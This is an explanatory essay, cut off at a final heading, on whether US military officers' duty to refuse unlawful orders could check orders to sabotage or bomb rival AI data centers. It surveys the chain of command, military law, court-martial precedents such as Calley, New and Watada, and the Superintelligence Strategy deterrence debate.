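# Military officers' duty to refuse unlawful orders as a check on attacks against AI infrastructure

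## What is the duty to refuse unlawful orders, and why does it bear on attacks on AI infrastructure?

Members of the armed forces in the United States and many other countries must obey lawful orders and must refuse some unlawful ones. American military law presumes that an order relating to military duty is lawful, so anyone who disobeys one risks a criminal conviction if a court-martial later finds that it was lawful. The presumption does not apply to a patently unlawful order, meaning one that a person of ordinary sense would know to be illegal, such as an order to shoot a prisoner. Refusal means declining to carry out the order. Objecting, delaying, retiring and resigning are different acts with different legal consequences, although public debate often confuses them.

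Some people count on this duty as a safeguard against a reckless or mistaken use of force, expecting that a general would refuse a president's terrible order and so stop it from being carried out. Since 2025, the orders people worry about have included attacks on AI infrastructure, meaning the data centers, chips, networks and power supplies used to train and run advanced AI. Former officials and prominent technologists have discussed such attacks in print, some predicting them and others presenting them as an option to prepare.

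### How an order reaches the unit that carries it out

Under section 162 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, an order to use force goes from the president to the secretary of defense, and then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the president directs otherwise. A combatant commander is a four-star general or admiral who commands forces from several services, either in a region (Indo-Pacific Command, for instance) or for a function (Cyber Command). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* distinguishes these commands, which conduct operations, from the military departments, such as the Army, which organize, train and equip the forces. The heads of the services are therefore not in the operational chain of command.

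Suppose a president decided to bomb a data center in China. The president would instruct the secretary of defense, who would approve an order to the commander of Indo-Pacific Command. That commander would pass the task to a subordinate headquarters, probably the one that runs air operations in the Pacific, and the headquarters would assign it to a squadron. Below Indo-Pacific Command, the path varies a good deal with the weapon.

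Congress deliberately left the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, out of this chain. The chairman is the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary, but title 10 bars the chairman from commanding any of the armed forces. Congress settled this arrangement in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, largely to make one operational commander clearly responsible for each mission. In practice the chairman often handles the order anyway because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the chairman may transmit orders between the secretary and the combatant commanders.

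The chairman is the general the public would most expect to stop a bad order, but has no legal power to stop it. A chairman can advise against a strike and could decline to pass the order on, but the secretary could then send it directly. The combatant commander is the first person in uniform who both receives the order and commands the forces that would execute it.

### The two oaths

Officers and enlisted members both swear to support and defend the Constitution against all enemies, foreign and domestic. In the U.S. Army's *Oath of Enlistment*, the recruit also promises to obey the president and superior officers "according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice", the criminal code of the armed forces. The U.S. Army's *Oath of Commissioned Officers* contains no promise to obey, and the officer swears instead to "well and faithfully discharge the duties of the office".

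Federal law prescribes the same oath for military officers and everyone else who takes a federal office in the civil or uniformed services, except the president. A secretary of defense therefore swears the same oath as the combatant commander who receives the secretary's orders.

Officers, unlike enlisted members, do not swear to obey orders, and writers on military ethics emphasize this difference. According to The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders*, the enlisted oath deliberately rests on obedience to the chain of command and accountability lies with the officers, although enlisted members may not carry out unlawful orders either. An article from Marine Corps Base Quantico illustrates the difference with the My Lai massacre of 1968, when the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson put himself between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers.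 According to the article, Thompson could have faced a court-martial if the orders that day had been lawful.

The officer's oath leaves out the promise to obey orders, but this gives officers no extra license to disobey, because the Uniform Code punishes officers as well as enlisted members for disobeying a lawful order. The omission does support an expectation that officers will consider whether an order is lawful before they pass it down. People who hope that the military would stop an unlawful attack are relying mostly on that expectation.

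### Civilian control, and two kinds of illegality

Civilian control is the principle that elected and appointed civilians decide whether and how the country uses force. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war and fund the armed forces. Officers have a duty to give these civilians candid advice and then carry out their decisions, including ones the officers think foolish. An officer who carries out only the lawful orders he agrees with practices selective obedience, which shifts decisions about war from civilian leaders to officers, whom voters cannot remove.

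The duty to refuse unlawful orders is compatible with civilian control because no civilian has the authority to order a crime. This principle is easy to apply in theory when an order is plainly criminal, but much harder when its legality is doubtful, as it quite possibly would be for an order to attack AI infrastructure.

Part of the doubt arises because two separate bodies of law apply to any attack. The law on resort to force governs whether a state may use force at all. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defense against an armed attack or with Security Council authorization, and American law has its own rules on when a president needs congressional consent. The law of armed conflict governs how the fighting is done once it begins, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Under it, attackers may aim only at military objectives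 and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect.

An attack can violate the law on resort to force while complying with the law of armed conflict, or the reverse. A government can start an illegal war but strike only missile sites, and a government that is lawfully defending itself can still order its forces to bomb a hospital. An American strike on a Chinese data center in peacetime might breach the law on resort to force yet comply with the law of armed conflict, if the building served China's military and the expected harm to civilians was small. This distinction matters a lot to an officer because the familiar examples of orders that a soldier must refuse, such as orders to kill prisoners or villagers, all come from the law of armed conflict. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to refuse extends to an order that is illegal only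 because the war itself is illegal.

The legality of an attack also depends on its method. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, published at West Point, examines possible American sabotage of the data behind China's AI. It concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations, including some that disrupt a system or deny its use, would likely fall below the threshold at which international law recognizes a use of force. A government would then not need to justify them as self-defense, though other limits on what one state may do to another would still apply. The threshold is unsettled even for the best-known case, Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Many people argue that it was a use of force, but no state has asserted this. Bombing a facility would clearly be a use of force, which is one reason to treat cyber sabotage and air strikes separately in the proposals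 that follow.

### The proposals to sabotage or strike AI projects

The idea of attacking AI infrastructure predates the current debate among strategists. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike. He meant this as a way to enforce an international ban on dangerous AI training, and he did not single out any country.

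*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, brought the idea into national security policy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, that state might develop weapons that overwhelm every rival and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not trust a promise of peaceful use, and they would also have to fear that the leading state would lose control of its system and endanger everybody. The three conclude that rivals will therefore threaten to disable the project before it succeeds, and that they can do so because frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat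 to hide easily underground.

The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The possible measures range from covert interference with a training run to physical destruction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sums up the forecast as cyberattacks on foreign data centers "or even kinetic strikes on compute and energy infrastructure". *Superintelligence Strategy* partly predicts that states will behave this way and partly proposes making the behavior safer through agreed ladders of escalation, talks about red lines, and inspections. Its clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and each generation builds the next.

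The paper drew a good many objections, and in September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered them. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. Schmidt and Wang did not sign the reply.)

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the premise, pointing out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead look unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion, in which AI speeds up AI research, could turn a lead of months into an unbridgeable one. They cite the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have described this in similar terms. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis also questioned whether governments have the foresight to act against a racing rival. The reply to this objection seems stronger, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology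 and prepare to disrupt it.

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project, they observed, loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the racing state to spend on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. If that state pressed on regardless, they argue, its rivals would have proof of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not specify these steps, which would presumably include an order to bomb.

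Wildeford and Delaney also argued that MAIM compares poorly with nuclear deterrence, because retaliation would be less reliable and a victim might not know who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on preemption, so American action against Iran's nuclear program is a better comparison. Their reply may well save the argument that MAIM would deter, but it also makes the officers' position harder. Under MAIM, a commander would be ordered to strike before anyone had attacked, whereas a commander in a system of nuclear retaliation expects that order after an enemy attack.

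The objection most relevant to mistaken attacks is that states know too little about one another's AI progress. Rehman and his colleagues warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature strikes. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argued that rivals can barely observe one another's progress and that a sudden jump in capability could catch them off guard. Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for a red line to be of much use, though Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years. They largely agree with the critics about the danger of miscalculation, but they attribute it to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM, and they think MAIM's inspections and dialogue would reduce it. They may be right about the cause, but that would make no difference to a commander given an order based on a wrong estimate.

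Another dispute is over who the aggressor would be. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, that states could regard it as an act of war, and that sabotage in response is self-defense. They concede that few people see it this way yet, but expect norms to adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence. The disagreement turns on whether a rival's unfinished computer system can count as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states will perceive it as one. But that perception does not settle the legal question, and an officer who received the order tomorrow would have to judge it by the law in force then, even if norms later change.

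The idea had reached a mainstream Washington think tank by August 27, 2026, when Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published *Superpowers and AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. Press coverage made it sound as if Stokes had called for bombing China, so this section treats his paper and his later comments separately.

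The report's executive summary recommends that policymakers rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington could step in to keep China from reaching AGI. It does not mention strikes. The passages on force come from the body of the report, as journalists quoted it. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, cites a passage on how a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and a sentence noting that conventional munitions can destroy data centers. According to other coverage, the report advises Washington to consider strikes on Chinese data centers, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most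 dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

A week later, at an online event on September 3, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned the science of nuclear weapons and used it to work out policy. Some coverage wrongly attributed that comparison to the report.

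CNAS is calling for planning and rehearsal, with strikes among the options. It is also less confident than *Superintelligence Strategy* about what a strike would prevent. CNAS states in the summary that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and it allows that AGI might emerge without anyone being able to observe it clearly. Both points weaken the case for attacking on a particular day.

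William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned that strikes on Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He said that carrying them out because of how the centers might or might not be used in future "would be the height of recklessness". His objection is mainly about prudence, but it also bears on law, because attacking something for what it may later become is a preventive strike. Iran has already attacked data centers, sending drones against Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. According to The Intercept (2026), this was the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history.

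An order to attack a rival's AI project could be unlawful, because the country had no right to use force or because the target was civilian. It could also be lawful on its face but mistaken, because the intelligence was bad or because the rival was far from the breakthrough the president feared. The duty to refuse applies to unlawful orders, while much of the worry about AI and war concerns mistaken ones. Whether the duty can serve as a check depends on whether officers would refuse, given their training and the penalties for misjudging an order. It also depends on whether they could refuse, given what they would know at the time and how easily a president could replace them, and on whether they should, in a country where civilians are meant to decide.

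## Which orders must an American officer refuse?

An American officer must refuse an order to commit an obvious crime. With other orders, the law mostly leaves officers to decide for themselves whether to obey and to answer for that decision afterward. The Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes people who disobey lawful orders, but it has no article that punishes people simply for obeying unlawful ones. If an officer shoots prisoners on command, prosecutors charge the officer with murder, and the command is no defense.

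Most of the relevant rules and cases appear in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a reference for lawyers whose clients in uniform have doubts about an order. (The Orders Project, founded in 2020, connects service members with experienced attorneys.)

### How the code punishes disobedience

Article 90 makes it a crime to willfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. The maximum penalty in time of war is death. At other times it is five years' confinement, loss of all pay, and a dishonorable discharge (dismissal, for officers). Article 92 covers other failures to obey. Violating a lawful general order, such as a published regulation, carries up to two years' confinement, and failing to obey another lawful order from a member of the armed forces carries up to six months. Article 92 also punishes dereliction of duty, whether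 willful or negligent.

To convict under Article 90, prosecutors must prove that the order was a specific command directed at the accused personally, and that the accused knew of it and intentionally defied it. An officer who says he would refuse a future order has not yet violated the article. But if an order requires immediate action, an officer commits the offense when he states his refusal and makes no move to comply.

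Officers who refuse together take a larger risk. Under Article 94, officers who refuse orders in concert, intending to override lawful military authority, commit mutiny, and the penalty can be death. Generals who agreed to block a strike would need to be right that the order was unlawful.

Neither Article 90 nor Article 92 fits very well when an officer defies the president directly. Dan Maurer, a law professor and retired Army judge advocate (a uniformed lawyer), examines their wording in *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency* (2024), using the example of a nuclear launch order. Article 90 covers commands from a superior commissioned officer, and the president and the secretary of defense are civilians. Article 92's provision on individual orders covers only those from members of the armed forces. A prosecutor would have to charge dereliction of duty, which Maurer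 considers a strained reading, or use a broad charge such as conduct unbecoming an officer in a novel way.

If Maurer is right, a combatant commander who refuses the secretary's order runs less risk of prison than a squadron commander who refuses the same order further down the chain of command, because the squadron commander's order comes from a superior officer. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs often relays the secretary's orders, but this probably does not raise the combatant commander's risk, because military courts attribute an order to whoever originated it. In a 1953 case that the Orders Project cites, the Court of Military Appeals faulted a charge of disobeying a captain because the captain had only passed on his general's order.

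The gap protects a commander from conviction, but a president can still reprimand him, relieve him of command or start his retirement. Maurer expects that a president would at least replace him with someone who will comply.

### The presumption of lawfulness and the defense of superior orders

Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an executive order that sets the rules for military trials, an order is presumed lawful unless it is patently illegal. To be lawful, an order must come from someone with authority to give it, relate to military duty, and not violate the recipient's statutory or constitutional rights. The recipient's conscience, religion or personal philosophy does not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

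The presumption is much older than the Manual. *Why the “Orders Project” is troubling* (2020) quotes the traditional rule that a subordinate who decides for himself whether an order is lawful is generally being insubordinate. The only exceptions are orders so far beyond a commander's power "as to admit of no rational doubt of their unlawfulness".

The Manual's tests mostly concern the relationship between the person giving the order and the person receiving it, and they offer little help when an order would harm anyone else. *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) gives the example of a drone operator ordered to fire on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, as in the American boat strikes of 2025. The order comes through the chain of command, relates to a military mission and violates none of the operator's own rights. Nothing in the Manual's description of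 a superior officer's order would mark it as unlawful. The Manual separately defines a *general* order as unlawful if it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, but an operator without legal training could hardly tell whether a strike on a boat does.

Under Rule 916(d) of the Rules for Courts-Martial, people charged for something they did under orders have a defense unless they knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The second condition prevents defendants from escaping conviction by claiming that they were unusually slow to understand.

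In both kinds of case, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful. The judge treats this as a question of law, so the service members serving as jurors do not vote on it. The officer may have had only minutes to decide whether to obey, while the judge rules months later with briefs from both sides.

An officer who obeys an unlawful order has a defense if he reasonably believed it was lawful, but one who refuses a lawful order usually has none, even if he sincerely believed it was unlawful. An officer in real doubt therefore normally faces less personal legal risk if he obeys.

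### Three classes of order

| Order | An officer who obeys | An officer who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Commits no offense | Risks conviction, even if the refusal was sincere |
| Unlawful but not criminal | Rarely faces any criminal penalty | Commits no offense if the judge agrees that the order was unlawful, but risks conviction if the judge does not |
| Patently unlawful | Risks conviction for the crime itself, with no defense of superior orders | Commits no offense, but may still lose the post |

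Many orders that service members have found intolerable are lawful. In *(Un)lawful Orders*, Ghiotto cites a service member who refused the anthrax vaccine because he believed the order was unlawful. A court-martial sentenced him to thirty days' confinement, reduction to the lowest rank and a bad-conduct discharge. Officers are also punished for refusing lawful orders. In 2010 Lieutenant Colonel Terrence Lakin, an Army doctor, refused to deploy to Afghanistan because he doubted that Barack Obama was eligible to be president. A court-martial sentenced him to dismissal and six months in prison.

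Orders that are unlawful but not criminal tend to be petty. Military courts have rejected an order to report personal finances while on leave, an order not to write any checks, and an order not to drink alcohol before turning 21. Eugene Fidell, a scholar of military justice at Yale Law School, wrote in Just Security in October 2020 that an order to attend a campaign rally would be illegal because it would serve no valid military purpose and Defense Department rules forbid partisan activity on duty. He was less sure whether a Marine Band musician could have refused to play at a White House event that looked very much like campaigning.

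Someone who obeys such an order has usually hurt nobody, so prosecutors have nothing to charge. Obedience was once riskier. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a naval captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship on the president's orders, because Congress had not allowed seizures of that kind. Later statutes largely shield federal employees from being sued personally.

An officer clearly must refuse an order only if it is patently unlawful. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which states this duty most directly, requires members of the armed forces to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit law of war violations", such as orders to fire on the shipwrecked or to kill defenseless people under their control. In 1995 the highest military court described the duty almost as narrowly. It held that the duty applies only if the order requires a positive act that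 is a crime, and is so far outside the commander's power that nobody could rationally doubt its illegality.

A president could reduce or cancel the penalty for obeying even an order of this kind. According to an article on presidential immunity in Just Security, the pardon power covers offenses under the Uniform Code, and in his first term Donald Trump pardoned or granted clemency to service members accused or convicted of war crimes.

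Some of the most serious orders fit none of the three classes because the person receiving them cannot see that they direct a crime. Suppose a commander knows a building is a clinic but orders a pilot to bomb it, describing it as a headquarters. The commander has ordered a war crime, but the pilot, who neither knows this nor has any reason to suspect it, can rely on Rule 916(d). Under the *Law of War Manual*, subordinates need not screen orders for doubtful points of law, and may presume orders are lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. The duty to refuse is also limited when the subordinate is "not competent to evaluate" whether the order breaks the rules. These provisions seem reasonable for a pilot, but they weaken the duty as the facts become more technical or more secret.

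### The clear case: My Lai

On March 16, 1968, an American platoon under Lieutenant William Calley entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai and found only unarmed men, women and children, who did not resist. The soldiers gathered the villagers into groups. Calley and one of his men opened fire on one group, then moved to another of 75 to 100 people and killed most of them. Ghiotto notes that one soldier refused to join in and another refused to hand over his weapon when Calley ordered him to.

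The Army charged Calley with premeditated murder. He testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered the troops to kill every living thing in the village. Medina denied telling them to kill women and children. The judge instructed the panel that such an order, if Medina gave it, was unlawful. The panel then had to decide whether Calley knew the order was unlawful, considering his rank, education, officer training and field experience. If he did not know, the panel had to decide whether a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

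The panel convicted Calley of murdering 22 people and sentenced him to life in prison, which the reviewing general reduced to 20 years. In 1973 the Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction. It reasoned that even the most ignorant person in the Army in Vietnam would have known that he could not kill those villagers.

Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who protected some of the villagers, is the usual example of a soldier who did the right thing that day, but he did not refuse an order, because nobody had ordered him to kill. He saw the killing from the air, landed, and told his crew to fire on the American soldiers if they attacked the people he was trying to rescue. Thirty years later the Army awarded him the Soldier's Medal.

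Calley's case was easy because everyone on the ground could see who the victims were. Calley did not need an intelligence report or a lawyer to know that infants in their mothers' arms were not fighting him. An officer at a headquarters who receives a list of coordinates has to rely on other people's descriptions of what is there.

### A failed challenge: *United States v. New*

Michael New, an Army medic, is the best-known example of a soldier who refused an order on legal grounds and lost. In 1995 his battalion prepared to join a United Nations peacekeeping force in Macedonia, and his commanders ordered the soldiers to wear UN patches and headgear with their American uniforms. New believed this would transfer his allegiance to the UN without his consent.

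New's battalion commander met with him three times, and a military lawyer briefed the whole unit on the legality of the mission. But on October 10 New appeared at formation in his ordinary uniform. About an hour later the battalion commander gave him a second chance, and he refused again, saying he would not change unless someone showed him the legal authority.

At his court-martial, New argued that the deployment was illegal because President Clinton had misled Congress about the mission's legal basis, and that this made the uniform order illegal too. He also argued that the order broke the Army's uniform regulation, breached his enlistment contract and amounted to involuntary servitude. The judge rejected these arguments before the panel could consider them. He found that the commanders had the authority to modify the uniform, and that an order about clothing was not an order to deploy.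 He also held that the legality of the deployment was a political question, which a court-martial could not decide. The panel convicted New of failing to obey a lawful order and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge.

In 1999, the Army's appeals court upheld New's conviction in *United States v. New*, in an opinion by Senior Judge Toomey. New had raised the defense of superior orders, arguing that the order he was really following was the uniform regulation. Toomey replied that this defense protects only people who obey orders. He also wrote, quoting an earlier decision, that "the soldier must be conditioned to err on the side of obedience". The highest military court affirmed the result in 2001.

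New's claims were weak, and he admitted that he had only skimmed the regulation he relied on. A defendant with a stronger objection might do better on the facts, but would still carry a heavy burden of showing that the order was illegal, and the judge could still decline to examine the president's decision to use the armed forces.

### Should Congress define an unlawful order?

In November 2025 six members of Congress released a video urging troops to disobey illegal orders, and President Trump accused them of sedition. One of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, said in the video that the laws were clear. Maurer disagreed in January 2026. He pointed out that neither the Uniform Code nor the Manual defines an unlawful order, and that the code contains no duty to disobey one that is backed by a criminal penalty. He proposed six amendments:

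- A new Article 90a would define an order as unlawful if it directs a crime or a breach of any American law or treaty, conflicts with the recipient's rights, exceeds the giver's authority, violates the Constitution, or is not clear and specific enough to serve a valid military purpose.
- A new Article 90b would make it a crime to issue an unlawful order knowingly or recklessly, or to pass one on knowingly. Maurer included the ban on passing orders on because an order may originate with the president or the secretary of defense, who are civilians.
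- Dereliction of duty under Article 92 would include failing to disobey an unlawful order.
- Rule 916(d) would adopt the new definition.
- The Manual would define a patently illegal order as one whose criminality the subordinate knows or would be obvious to a civilian without legal training. A subordinate could no longer infer that an order was lawful solely from the superior's rank, the routine nature of the task or trust in the superior's judgment.
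- The federal law requiring exemplary conduct from commanders would tell them to reject unlawful orders. When legality was substantially uncertain, they would have to take reasonable steps to confirm it, such as consulting a judge advocate.

Maurer's package appears to expand the duty to disobey, though he presents it as a clarification that contradicts no existing case law. The military's highest court has limited that duty to manifest crimes, whereas his definition covers any order that breaches a treaty, presumably including the UN Charter, or exceeds the president's constitutional powers. An officer who obeyed an order to join a war that Congress had not authorized might then be committing an offense. Because dereliction can be negligent, prosecutors could in principle also charge an officer for following an order that was merely too vague. Rule 916(d) would still offer a defense to people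 who reasonably failed to recognize that an order was unlawful, but more of them would have to prove their case at trial.

In a 2020 article in Just Security, Fidell anticipated a proposal of this kind and thought it unnecessary. He saw the appeal of asking Congress to clarify military law, but concluded that the law was "probably as clear as it can be" because military operations vary too much and too many people have the authority to give orders. He recommended that a soldier with serious doubts consult a judge advocate, who would know the precedents, unless the order demands immediate action. If no lawyer is available, the soldier can ask a more senior officer to countermand the order.

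Fidell is right that no definition would settle the hard cases. An officer who knows that an order is unlawful if it breaches a treaty still has to work out whether a particular strike breaches one. But the law looks less clear in the sourcebook that Fidell co-edits. The Orders Project lists 19 issues for lawyers to consider, including what effect a Justice Department opinion has on the lawfulness of an order, but the list doesn't answer that question. Courts have had few chances to answer it. Maurer quotes the legal scholar Mark Osiel's observation that prosecutors tend to bring only the easiest cases, those involving obvious atrocities.

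The unanswered question about Justice Department opinions matters a great deal if the order comes from the White House. Ghiotto imagines a president who orders a commando team to kill a political rival after obtaining a supporting opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. He says the opinion would give the order a "gloss of lawfulness". To refuse, officers without legal training would have to reject the government's legal reasoning and risk prison if they were wrong. He concludes that they would have an incentive to obey even in a case this extreme. That may be too pessimistic about an assassination, which most officers would surely recognize as murder. His argument is more persuasive for a military strike abroad, where a legal opinion could address questions that are in dispute.

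Mark Hertling, a retired lieutenant general, expects far more of officers. After the lawmakers' video, he wrote in The Bulwark that officers are "constitutional circuit breakers" whose job is to evaluate orders and stop unlawful ones before they reach the enlisted ranks. He argued that refusing an unlawful order "is not optional" for an officer and described it as an obligation of law, professional ethics and tradition.

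This is probably fair as a description of the profession's ideals, but it overstates the criminal law. Rule 916(d) applies the same test to a general and a private, and removes the defense of obedience to orders only where the illegality is known or obvious. Rank still matters in practice, since the judge in Calley's trial allowed the panel to weigh his rank and officer training in deciding what he knew. A prosecutor might also argue that officers who pass on unlawful orders are already derelict, because a duty under Article 92 can arise from custom, but this use of the article is untested.

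Christopher Fonzone, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, described a narrower duty in Just Security's *What the Law of Military Obedience Can (and Can’t) Do*. He wrote that service members must refuse to break clear and well-known rules, but that nobody should expect military disobedience to save the country from orders that are merely unwise or "legally contested".

Congress does not appear to have acted on Maurer's proposals. In a fact sheet, the Project on Government Oversight has urged members to address the confusion, arguing that the obligation to refuse is unequivocal in law but hard to explain, which makes it easier for a president to portray any mention of it as sedition. By contrast, Representative Ryan Zinke introduced a House resolution on December 4, 2025, condemning the lawmakers' video as dangerous and seditious. Congress.wiki records no progress on it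 after its referral to committee that day. Congress would most naturally change the code through the annual defense bill. The first 86 amendments to the fiscal 2027 bill listed in House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026) include none on unlawful orders, though members filed many more amendments. Maurer doubted that Trump would sign such a law and offered his draft as a template for when the politics are more favorable.

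## Must officers refuse orders to fight an illegal war?

American law almost certainly does not require an officer to refuse an order just because it is part of an illegal war. A war can be illegal because the president began it without congressional approval that the Constitution required, or because it breaches the UN Charter. An attack on a rival's AI project might well be illegal for one or both reasons, since it would probably start a conflict. But the duty to refuse covers orders to commit crimes, and American courts have not treated taking part in an illegal war as a crime in itself.

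### Why an unconstitutional war does not make each order criminal

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Four days later, Rachel VanLandingham, a law professor and former Air Force judge advocate, argued in *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs* (VanLandingham, 2026) that the war was unconstitutional because Congress had no part in starting it. But she concluded that orders to fight it created no legal duty to disobey.

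Her starting point is that the duty to disobey covers only orders to commit crimes, such as killing a sleeping detainee.

Most of her argument depends on her next premise, that an order to attack enemy forces is not an order to commit a crime. Acts of war that are otherwise lawful remain lawful even when the war itself is illegal. She imagines an American F-16 bombing Danish soldiers in Greenland during an invasion that violates both the Constitution and international law. The pilot would not be a murderer, because the law of armed conflict permits killing enemy troops regardless of who started the war. Even the pilot who drops the first bomb is protected, since that law applies as soon as one state uses armed force against another. The rule has a practical purpose, because soldiers on the aggressor's side would have less reason to spare prisoners and civilians if they were criminals whatever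 they did.

An order to join an unconstitutional war is therefore unlawful but not criminal, so obeying it is the safer course. VanLandingham notes that military judges have been reluctant even to consider whether a war is illegal when someone refuses to fight in it. She also points out that orders lose any trace of the constitutional issue as they pass down the chain of command; a squadron receives only a target and a time.

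The argument seems sound as international law. It is a little less secure as American law, because the Uniform Code defines murder as an unlawful killing without justification or excuse, and killing in war is usually justified because the soldier was properly performing a legal duty. A prosecutor could argue that nobody has a legal duty to fight a war that the Constitution forbids. *Little v. Barreme*, the 1804 ruling against a naval captain who had followed the president's orders, offers this theory some support. But that was a civil suit over property, and a court would have to extend it a long way to convict a pilot of murder.

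VanLandingham's conclusion is also limited to attacks on soldiers and barracks. This matters for AI infrastructure because an order to attack a civilian target may be criminal even in a legal war.

### What happened to officers who tried

The 1995 decision that the duty to refuse orders covers only manifest crimes also dealt with illegal wars. It concerned Captain Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army Reserve doctor who refused to take part in the Gulf War. The highest military court held that the principle associated with the Nuremberg trials, that a soldier must not obey a criminal order, applies to individual acts committed in wartime and not to a government's decision to wage war.

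First Lieutenant Ehren Watada went further than most objectors in trying to get a court to judge the legality of a war. In June 2006 he refused to deploy to Iraq with his brigade. Just Security describes his objections as both legal and moral. He was not a pacifist and offered to serve in Afghanistan. The Army charged him with missing movement (failing to deploy with one's unit) and with conduct unbecoming an officer for his public statements against the war.

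Before the trial, the military judge ruled that Watada could not defend himself by arguing that the war was illegal, because that was a political question. The court-martial opened in February 2007. Watada had signed a statement admitting that he had deliberately stayed behind, and the judge decided that this amounted to a confession to missing movement. Watada had not intended it as a confession, since he still maintained that he had been right to refuse. Within days of the trial's opening, the judge declared a mistrial over the defense's objection. A federal judge then barred the Army from trying Watada again on the main charge, because the Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offense. The government dropped its appeal in 2009, and the Army discharged him under other than honorable conditions.

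Watada avoided prison because of a procedural mistake. No court accepted his view of the war, or even heard evidence on it.

Captain Nathan Smith challenged the legality of a war in court without disobeying orders. He was an intelligence officer in Kuwait, working on the campaign against the Islamic State. He supported the campaign and called the enemy "an army of butchers." But Congress had not specifically authorized the war, and the Obama administration relied on the 2001 and 2002 authorizations for fighting al-Qaeda and Iraq. In May 2016 Smith sued the president, arguing that the War Powers Resolution of 1973 required the president to get Congress's approval within 60 days. He also asked for a published legal justification so that he could judge whether his service was consistent with his oath.

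In *Smith v. Obama* (2016), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit. She held that Smith had no standing to sue, because uncertainty about whether a war is legal is not a concrete injury, and that the dispute was a political question. She did not decide whether the war was lawful, or whether a soldier could sue if he objected to the fighting or claimed that the government had forced him into it in violation of his own rights.

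Smith had argued that he faced an injury whether he disobeyed and risked punishment or obeyed and broke his oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Smith v. Obama*, he relied on *Little v. Barreme* to claim a duty to disobey. The judge answered that there is "no right, let alone a duty, to disobey military orders" merely because one questions whether Congress authorized the wider campaign. She added that if anyone had violated the War Powers Resolution, it was President Obama. She called Smith's reading of the officer's oath "extremely expansive and apparently novel" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2017).

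A commentator at Just Security who had reviewed Smith's brief also concluded that orders to Smith would have been lawful, and that he would have broken no law by following them, even if the resolution had required the president to withdraw troops months earlier.

VanLandingham quotes the judge's sentence about disobedience as evidence of how courts would react, but it is weaker authority than she implies. Smith appealed, and he had left the Army by July 2018, so the D.C. Circuit (2018) dismissed the case as moot and vacated the 2016 order. The sentence still shows how one experienced judge saw the problem, though it is not binding. The 1995 decision is the better precedent for her view.

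Maniscalco (2018), in *The Constitutional Objector*, proposed a remedy that does not rely on the courts. Congress would let service members sit out a war whose authorization they doubted, much as it already accommodates conscientious objectors. If enough of them did so, Congress and the president would have to authorize the war or end it. This might work for a campaign lasting years, but it could do very little about a strike planned in secret and finished overnight.

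### When does an attack count as a war?

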